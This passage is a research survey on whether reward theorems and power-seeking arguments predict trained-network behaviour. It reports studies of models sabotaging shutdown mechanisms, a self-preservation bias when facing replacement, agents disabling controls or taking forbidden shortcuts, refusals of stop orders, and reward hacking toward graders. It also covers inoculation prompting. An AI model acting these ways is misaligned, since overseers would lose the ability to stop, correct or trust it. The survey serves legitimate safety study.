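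The example shows that this kind of argument is unreliable, but not that the inductive bias of networks favours safe goals. Turner's essay is mainly about models that have been through pre-training and a little RLHF. In the discussion below it, Turner agreed that training powerful reasoning models for a very long time with rewards based on task outcomes could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency. This concern is about what such training directly reinforces, so it doesn't depend on how many reward functions favour power.

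The theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open does not predict how a particular trained network will behave. It is compatible with a network that resists shutdown and with one that accepts it, because either could have been trained on a reward from the majority or the minority of an orbit. The theorem could be tested by training a large group of agents in the same environment, each with a different arrangement of the same rewards. If the agents learned to pursue their rewards competently and the environment had the required symmetries, at least half of those with a clear preference should keep their options open.

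## Whether trained agents and language models seek power

A language model can end its response at any point by choosing the end token. If ending the response counts as shutdown, continuing keeps open all the longer texts that the model could still write. Most reward functions defined over whole responses give the highest reward to text that runs to the length limit, and the same reasoning applies at every token.

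### The end token as an off switch

This is only an illustration, because nothing is switched off when a chatbot finishes a response. Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ = 50,000 ordinary tokens besides the end token, and each finished text has an independent reward from the same continuous distribution. With one token left before the length limit, the model can stop, which gives one particular text, or continue to any of 50,000 others. Stopping is best with probability 1 in 50,001. With $m$ tokens left, the probability is

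$$\frac{1}{1+V+V^2+\dots+V^m},$$

which is one in 2.5 billion for two tokens and less than $10^{-2349}$ for 500.

Discounting makes stopping more attractive, but continuing is still usually best. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and each extra token reduces their value by 1%, stopping is best only about 1% of the time, because its reward has to exceed 0.99.

Actual rewards are far from typical. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model that has just answered correctly can't gain by writing more. Some developers also reward brevity. *WebSeer* (2025) penalizes a search agent for long output, with a penalty that rises from 0 at an expected length to 1 at a hard limit, enough to cancel a perfect score for correctness. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward for correct answers so that shorter ones earn more,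 and reports shorter responses with no loss of accuracy.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a general way to make an optimal agent go to the shutdown state, which is to give that state a reward of zero and every other state a negative reward.

### Agents trained on games

Turner and Tadepalli's discussion of Montezuma's Revenge is a derivation they call semi-formal, not an experiment. They let the reward depend only on the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens, with different rooms, scores and inventories, so most arrangements of the rewards favour leaving.

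For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the paper uses a simpler reward that adds a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. Swapping the values of a key and a sword is supposed to turn an agent that stays into one that leaves. But the paper's list of what a more adventurous agent could hold includes a sword and a key together. If both items have positive values, the pair is worth more than a key alone, so a fully competent agent would leave to collect both, regardless of which was worth more. Swapping the values would not change its choice.

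A direct test of the theorem would have to rearrange the rewards from one agent to the next. No published deep reinforcement learning experiment seems to do this. The closest ones use a single reward that the designers chose.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small simulated warehouse with an off switch. To reach its goal, the agent has to cross a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends. The agent loses 1 point per step, even while frozen, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. If the direct route took 10 steps and the detour added 4, going straight to the goal would score −30 on average, while pressing the button first would score 36.

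Two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well across tasks of this sort, but did badly on hidden measures of what the designers wanted. An agent that presses the button has learned that doing so increases the total it collects under this reward. If the 50 points were in a cell before the corridor, the best policy would ignore the button. The theorem is about how often each case arises, which an experiment with one reward can't measure.

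*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) offers a little evidence that survival is useful under rewards people choose. In some Atari games, including Breakout, an agent can get a high score if its only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive. The researchers trained their own agents on curiosity alone and hid the end of the game from them, so that avoiding death could not explain the agents' scores. But game designers usually make dying a disadvantage, so this is weak evidence about whether survival would be useful under shuffled rewards.

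*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes grid-world agents that can press buttons to make the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues trained them with a reward that encourages them to vary how long they run. The researchers measured neutrality about episode length by the entropy of the lengths each agent chose. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1 bit, and one that chooses the longer 90% of the time scores 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness. Deep reinforcement learning can therefore produce agents that depart from the general tendency to seek power when the reward encourages it, at least in a small grid.

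### What language models write about power

Tests of language models could provide evidence for the theorem or for the looser thesis that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, are useful for most goals. Thorstad stresses that agents may not pursue such subgoals even if they are useful. A model might also copy patterns from its training text, which contains many kinds of human schemes to deceive others and gain power, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025).

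Researchers can test the theorem only by varying the reward. To tell whether the looser thesis or habit explains why a model pursues a subgoal, they can make the subgoal useless for the task and see whether the model still pursues it.

InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a model 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. The model only has to write an answer, and a second model judges whether that answer shows the behaviour in question. Some prompts strongly hint at the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and is asked whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches".

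Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these scenarios to follow a model through its training. They tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. Its developers first trained it to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning, then used DPO and finally RLVR. These are the results at five of the checkpoints:

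| Checkpoint | Answers flagged, of 76 | Rate (95% interval) | Agreement with a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% (15.8–35.5%) | 75.0% |
| DPO | 29 | 38.2% (27.6–48.7%) | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% (34.2–57.9%) | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% (13.2–31.6%) | 77.6% |
| RLVR, final | 9 | 11.8% (5.3–19.7%) | 88.2% |

Most of the rise happened during DPO, before RLVR began. The rate ranged from 34.2% to 40.8% across the five RLVR checkpoints before step 200, so the peak may be partly chance. The later fall is more convincing, because the rate dropped at every checkpoint tested after step 200. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 scenarios went from flagged to not flagged and only 3 went the other way. An imbalance that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same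 family, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of RLVR.

The judges' unreliability is a bigger problem than the number of scenarios. At the peak, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on 55.3% of answers, while two judges who each flagged 46% at random would agree on about 50%. Agreement was much higher at the end, partly because few answers were flagged by then. Two judges who each flagged 11.8% at random would agree on 79%.

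Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it reaches an answer. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, more of their responses would have been cut off before they proposed anything, leaving less for the judge to flag. Alparslan and colleagues don't list this as a limitation. Running the same checkpoints with a much higher limit would show how much the cutoff matters.

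If the fall is real, it is evidence against the expectation that more reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power, but not against the theorem, because the model was trained on only one set of rewards, mostly for answers that a program could check. Alparslan and colleagues note that rewarding correct mathematical answers gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown.

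Small changes to the prompt can have larger effects than the whole of OLMo's training. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short instructions to each InstrumentalEval scenario. One encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. These are the shares of answers that a judge flagged for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters:

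| Model | Told to preserve its ability to act | Told to accept being overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Base, after pre-training only | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The base model is the most interesting because it had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. About a quarter of its usable answers were still flagged when the prompt forbade such behaviour, which suggests that it learned the behaviour from text. The 60% is weaker evidence, since the prompt more or less instructed the model to give those answers. Hoscilowicz didn't report a run without either instruction, so we can't tell from these figures what the models would write without one.

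Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, found a self-preservation bias that is hard to explain by its usefulness. They asked 23 models to decide whether one software system should replace another. Each model judged the same facts twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. In most models, the assigned role overrode the evidence in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. The models made up drawbacks of switching when they faced replacement and dismissed those drawbacks when they were the successor.

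An agent that cared only about the assigned objective would choose the better software, whichever role it had, so the bias toward keeping an inferior system isn't instrumental reasoning about the task. The models may have a goal of their own, or they may be writing what a person defending a job would write. Either explanation could account for why the bias became weaker when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the same system, and stronger when it described the two as competitors.

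Researchers at the University of California have found that models also act to preserve other models. One explanation they suggest, according to Fortune (2026), is that the models learned from human data to reproduce a human instinct to protect others. Saving another model isn't obviously useful for the task, so habit is again at least as plausible an explanation as the looser thesis.

### Refusing to shut down in the middle of a task

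In 2025, the safety organisation Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, also from 2025, reports a similar experiment with a stricter measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem, so trying to save its work first counted as a failure. Each condition had 1,000 runs:

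| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

In the second condition, whenever the model failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Palisade's own clearer prompts had only reduced it, and Google DeepMind's researchers confirmed that those prompts worked less well than the ones they wrote themselves. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

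The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. The model had two conflicting instructions, and nobody had told it which mattered more. Summerfield and colleagues make the same criticism of this kind of research. Nobody would see a threat to humanity in a model that wavers between two desserts because it was told to recommend one but learned that the other is better.

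A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the model still showed instrumental convergence, because it reasoned that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. In the commenter's view, an explicit instruction had merely outweighed this reasoning. Another commenter replied by distinguishing a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which shutdown interferes with the present task, from a general one, in which reinforcement learning has left the model inclined to preserve itself in any situation. The last row of the table fits the narrow version, since the model always shut down once the problems were finished and staying on no longer helped to solve them.

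This gives some support to the looser thesis, since the resistance stopped once it was no longer useful. But finishing the problems also removed the conflict between instructions, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Many of the failures may also have come from the models treating the situation as a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

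### Agents with real tools and a useful shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied how useful a shortcut was while leaving the permissions unchanged. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. A program then checked the state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the results depended much less on a judge's opinion.

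The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, or 66.3%, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The following counts come from the paper's reported differences between conditions, each of which had 210 runs:

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Works | 4 |
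| Forbidden, and success is critical | Works | 4 |
| Rules are vague | Works | 14 |
| Allowed and useful | Works | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | Works | 1 |
| Forbidden | Blocked | 37 |

The 5.1% includes 18 runs in which the agent used a shortcut that the rules allowed. In the four conditions where the shortcut was forbidden and the official procedure worked, agents used the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%.

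Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points, from 4 runs to 37. The looser thesis would predict this, because the shortcut was then the only way to finish the task. Most agents still did not finish, though some may have lacked the skill to use the shortcut. Emphasising how much success mattered made no difference.

The best evidence in this section that usefulness matters comes from comparing the two conditions that allowed the shortcut. The rules were the same in both, but the agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. A habit of grabbing resources or disabling controls regardless of purpose should have appeared in both conditions. The agents therefore took such actions partly because they were useful, as predicted, although the actions were rare and some, such as leaving hidden notes for later sessions, are not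 standard examples of power-seeking.

The usefulness of the shortcut didn't fully determine the models' behaviour, either. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating the limits in the prompt or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The reminder didn't make the shortcut any less useful for finishing the task.

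The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed all seven tasks so that a shortcut would help. The results therefore can't show how often shortcuts help across a wide range of goals. They also found no direct evidence that the models were planning coherently against their users' wishes. In most of the cases they could confirm from the transcripts, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

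Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested for power-seeking in more routine work. Seven models administered a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks, and a judge looked for actions that went beyond what each task required, such as creating a hidden way back into the system. The judge flagged 51 tasks, and people confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and often started later tasks on its list without being asked. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucination.

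In some runs, the prompt included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. If models generally protected themselves to continue their work, this threat should have increased power-seeking. Before correction, the rate of power-seeking was 2.0% without the threat and 1.0% with it. When the prompt also included a warning that someone would review the model's methods, the rate was 2.1% with or without the threat. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair failed tasks and openly wrote that it wanted to get above 70%. This is a form of self-preservation, but it is also what someone making such a threat would want the model to do.

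These low rates depend on what counts as power-seeking. Partway through a run, the model received a security alert with the correct code and an instruction to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. If refusing a valid order to stop counts as power-seeking, the low rates greatly understate how often the models sought power.

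The models' explanations suggest that they refused because they did not accept the alerts as genuine, which is less alarming than refusing in order to stay on. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the alerts as attacks because they arrived as user messages, and inferred that someone had stolen the code. GPT-5.2 required a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed. A model trained to reject suspicious instructions may also reject a genuine one, even if it has no goal of staying on. Whatever the cause, a refusal has the same result for an operator who needs to stop the model.

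None of these language-model studies rearranged the rewards used in training, so the theorem can't be used to predict the rates they found. Krakovna and Kramar's version for trained agents comes closer to giving a prediction, but that prediction depends on which goal a model has learned. In Hoscilowicz's experiment, a short instruction lowered Qwen3's rate from 82% to 3%. That drop is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of staying in control, though it would fit a learned goal of doing what the prompt asks.

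## Why some theorems carried over to neural networks and others did not

The theorems that carried over best describe arithmetic done whenever a program adds up rewards or updates a policy. Potential-based bonuses cancel whether a table or a network chose the actions, which is why heavy shaping barely diverted the simulated humanoid from its task. To apply theorems about optimal policies to a trained network, one has to assume that training gets close to an optimal policy and that the reward determines what the network does in situations it never encountered. Some predictions also assume that the reward has become the network's goal.

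### How often training reaches the optimum

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested deep reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions they could compute exactly. They converted 155 deterministic benchmark problems into tables, some with tens of millions of states. The problems lasted between 10 and 200 steps and came from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and 33 grid worlds.

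They then trained networks on each problem for 5 million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems and DQN in 117. In 36 problems, neither did. Some of the unsuccessful networks may have come close, but failure was common even in short problems without randomness.

Theorists had already derived several formulas for how much experience a learner needs. With the full tables, Laidlaw and colleagues could compare these formulas with what PPO actually needed:

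| Basis of the formula | Rank correlation with PPO | Typical error | Accuracy in predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for a problem of that length | 0.24 | Factor of 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | Factor of 6.3 million | 72% |
| Number of states, for a learner that explores systematically | 0.26 | Factor of 20 | 67% |
| How far ahead the learner must consider rewards | 0.69 | Factor of 110,000 | 75% |
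| Effective horizon | 0.81 | Factor of 31 | 86% |

The first two columns cover only problems that PPO solved. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time, so the worst-case formula was almost useless for prediction.

The effective horizon is Laidlaw and colleagues' own measure, based on a very simple learner. At each step of an episode, this learner tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions and follows each sequence with $m$ runs of random play. It then adopts the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, it needs

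$$T^2A^km = T^2A^H, \qquad H = k+\log_A m$$

steps of experience. The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ that gives it at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where the player has three actions, the worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$ training steps. Using the effective horizon, which is at most 10.2, gives about 184 million training steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

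Deep reinforcement learning tends to work when the action that is best if followed by random play is also best if followed by perfect play. This was true of 104 of the 155 problems. PPO solved 77% of those and only 29% of the others.

The effective horizon can also be used to predict learning speed, which the shaping theorem does not address. Across 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, its predicted change in PPO's learning time correlated at 0.48 with the actual change. For DQN the correlation was only 0.35, and the older formula based on looking ahead did better, at 0.70.

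Later in 2023, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* extended the idea to problems with random transitions. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) proposed a reason for the original result. A model that has learned to imitate random play, when asked to act as in a high-scoring game, chooses each action as if random play will follow, although its later actions won't be random. In small MDPs, this inconsistency was often greatest where the effective horizon was long. The paper suggests that deep reinforcement learning approximates a policy of this kind.

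This helps explain why theorems about optimal policies predict so little about when a network will find a particular strategy. DQN, for example, failed to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. An exploit is also more likely to appear in training if the model's ordinary behaviour already happens to include it. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model in advance about ways to cheat, so it had much less searching to do.

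Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic problems partly because a learner can solve them by memorising one sequence of actions. The effective horizon therefore doesn't account for how a network generalises.

### A coin in a different place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied agents that reached the optimum in training but behaved differently in new levels. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, worth 10, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

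Running to the end and fetching the coin earn the same return on every training level. Both policies are optimal for the training problem, so a theorem about optimal policies can't determine which one a network will learn. An observer who infers a reward from behaviour faces the same ambiguity, but here the network's training resolves it.

A tabular learner could not have made this mistake. A level with the coin in the middle consists of states that the learner has never visited, so it would have learned nothing about how to act in them. The network shares parameters between levels, so it carried over both its skill at jumping and the wrong target.

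Features of the network and its training determine which target carries over. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the reward was always at a yellow line. When the agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys had good reason to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, they still usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

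More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In a maze with cheese near one corner, however, agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese's possible locations in training covered quite a large area.

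A change of algorithm can also help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained with the coin always on the right, then kept learning in the new levels without reward information. It learned to go for the coin. The ordinary agents had the same reward, so the reward can't explain the difference.

### The same reward under a different prompt

Changing the prompt used in training can have a similar effect on a language model. In inoculation prompting, engineers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. For example, one prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model that reward hacking counts as helpful, aligned behaviour in that training run. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

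Wichers and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the prompts that best elicited a behaviour before training also tended to suppress it best afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. A likely reason is that if the prompt already produces the behaviour, training does less to change how the model behaves without the prompt.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) used RLVR to train two Qwen models with an added sentence that pointed to a loophole. The models used the loophole nearly every time, but almost never when tested without the sentence.

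The protection is often weaker. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks cheated 49.8% of the time when tested with its training prompt. A model trained with inoculation prompting cheated 23.3% to 45.1% of the time under four different test prompts, with wide margins of error.

Because the prompt is part of the state, training a table under one prompt would not change its behaviour under any other. The *Countdown-Code* result resembles this only superficially, because in a table, cheating learned under a neutral prompt wouldn't spread to new problems either, so there would be nothing to inoculate against. With a network, the training prompt affects how far the cheating spreads.

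Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Inoculation suppressed the misalignment, but telling a model that it writes secure code could bring some of it back. Training prompts that mentioned malice prevented the misalignment almost completely, while those that only mentioned being evil were somewhat less effective.

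*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which fine-tuning could make models identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. After training with this prompt, no model identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to 90%.

The network's internal representation of a prompt helps predict when this will happen. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal states that different prompts produced in Qwen2.5 models. The behaviour returned more strongly when a prompt produced a state similar to the one during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours, but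 it fits the view that what a network learns spreads to inputs it represents in similar ways. A table has no such representations, so a tabular theorem can't predict which prompts will bring the behaviour back.

### Reward as an update and reward as a goal

Turner's doubt that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward comes from a 2022 argument about policy-gradient training. An update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If an agent gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations for recognising and moving rubbish. It strengthens computations about reward only if the network already has them and they contributed to the action.

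Turner argues that training selects as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward as for pursuing the reward itself. Turner was responding to the common argument that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. In CoinRun, reaching the right-hand end of the level always accompanied the reward, and the agents learned to do that.

Turner also objected to using convergence theorems as evidence. A person who learned by a tabular method that passes value back from every state would eventually cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. But someone who never tries the drug never receives the update that would lead them to seek it. Real agents don't try everything, so the theorems don't show that they will end up pursuing the highest reward available.

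How well this argument holds depends on the algorithm. An agent that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward clearly targets reward, but Turner was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods without such a search. The writer Gwern objected more broadly that reward is the target for many reinforcement learning algorithms, an argument mentioned in the online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*.

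Language models pose a further problem for the argument because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already contain computations about reward that it can reinforce. Turner has acknowledged overlooking this in 2022 and now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce models that mainly pursue the reward signal. Turner doesn't think most reward hacking is evidence that models do this. A model that writes the expected answers into its code passes the tests in an unintended way but may have no goal concerning reward.

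Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a test that doesn't depend on what a model writes about its motives. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, even though it needed the tool to complete its task.

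They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In separate tests of coding style, the models also became more sensitive to the grader's preferences during training. When the grader wasn't involved, their sensitivity to users' preferences, developers' preferences and a fictional regulation changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to the documents therefore can't easily explain the result.

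In one hand-picked example, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number. Stray metadata indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more inclined to follow its grader. It doesn't fully settle the dispute with Turner, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, to include a model that follows the grader only to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. The promise test also gave the model no opportunity to tamper with the reward signal, which Turner's stricter test for a reward optimiser requires.

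If this tendency grows, theorems about optimal policies could better predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun agent had only learned to run right, so it kept running right when the coin moved. A model that represents its grader can work out what the grader would reward in a situation that never came up in training. But its behaviour would depend on its beliefs about the grader, and in this experiment invented documents were enough to change those beliefs.

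### A tabular analysis that fitted language models

If reward acts through updates, a theorem about a single update should carry over more easily than one about where training ends. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a good example in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They studied entropy, a measure of how uncertain a policy is about its next action, which is zero when the policy always makes the same choice.

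For a tabular policy, they derived the approximate change in entropy after one policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\ \pi(a\mid s)A(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage over the policy's average.

Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and only one is correct. If the more likely answer is correct, the covariance is 0.071 and the entropy falls by $0.071\eta$. If the less likely answer is correct, the entropy rises by the same amount. Reinforcement learning should therefore make a model even more certain if it is usually right where it is confident.

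Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO and treating each response as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and entropy kept falling. Both the covariance and the rate at which entropy fell started large and then shrank. This similarity is only moderate evidence for the formula, because many quantities change quickly at the start of training and slowly later.

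Cui and colleagues provided stronger evidence by adding a KL penalty only to the tiny fraction of tokens with the highest covariance. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.654, compared with 0.003 for all tokens, as calculated for a closely related update rule. With the penalty, entropy stayed at more than ten times the level where it plateaued under ordinary GRPO, and Qwen2.5-32B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2.

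The prediction about entropy held for the stated reason, even though the network doesn't store its policy as a table. The formula describes a small update in states the policy is currently visiting, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about distant states or the end of training.

A tabular analysis leaves out how updating a network on some tokens changes its predictions for others. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training also reduced models' entropy on prompts, and that this entropy fell faster for prompts in the training subject than for other prompts. In a table, updating the entries for responses would not have changed the entries for prompts.

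Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between entropy $\mathcal{H}$ and test performance $R$:

$$R=-a e^{\mathcal{H}}+b.$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and its training data. With invented values of 0.2 and 0.7, performance would rise from 34% at an entropy of 0.6 to 48% at an entropy of 0.1. It could never exceed 50%, because the entropy can't fall below zero.

Like Gao and colleagues' formulas for over-optimisation, this relation is an empirical fit and doesn't follow from the theorem. It fitted training runs of 11 models with 500 million to 32 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues also fitted it to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The fit applies to training without measures to maintain entropy, and Cui and colleagues caution that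 other models and training data have shown different patterns.

### The case for studying finite problems

Skalse, who worked on several of the theorems about ambiguity and hackability, defends this kind of theory in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. "Reinforcement learning" can mean either a kind of problem or the algorithms for solving it, and Skalse's theory is about the problem. It covers which behaviour a reward favours, what data can reveal about a reward, and how much harm a wrong reward could do, none of which depends on how the system is trained.

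Skalse compares this to game theory, which helps explain conflicts between people who have never calculated an equilibrium. Skalse also argues that rewards will remain important because imitation keeps a system close to what people can already do. A chess program that learns only from human games might become slightly better than the people who played them, but inventing new strategies requires something like reward optimisation.

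This defence is convincing for results about what data can show, because those limits apply to a network of any size. Knowing them can help an engineer collect better data. In the delivery game from the section on preference comparisons, for example, the theorem showed that there was a gap in the data, but it couldn't predict how a neural network would fill it.

Skalse also wants theory to provide quantitative safety guarantees with explicit assumptions, because purely empirical methods seem inadequate for very powerful systems. Because the assumption behind the stopping rule for over-optimisation is explicit, we can see why its guarantee doesn't yet apply to large language models. The rule relies on an angle that nobody knows how to bound for these models.

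The agenda doesn't address whether a trained system will adopt the goal in its reward, a problem known as inner alignment. Skalse acknowledges this and says inner alignment may be a bigger problem than choosing the right reward. The CoinRun agents are a simple example of trained systems that didn't adopt the goal in their reward.

Turner advises researchers to stop looking for rewards that would be safe to maximise, because training is unlikely to produce a system that maximises them. Skalse expects that people will eventually tell an AI system to optimise a reward in a large, open-ended domain. If so, theorems about imperfect rewards will become more relevant to how such systems behave. The o3 experiment gives this view some support, because continued reinforcement learning made the model give more weight to its predictions of what its grader would reward.
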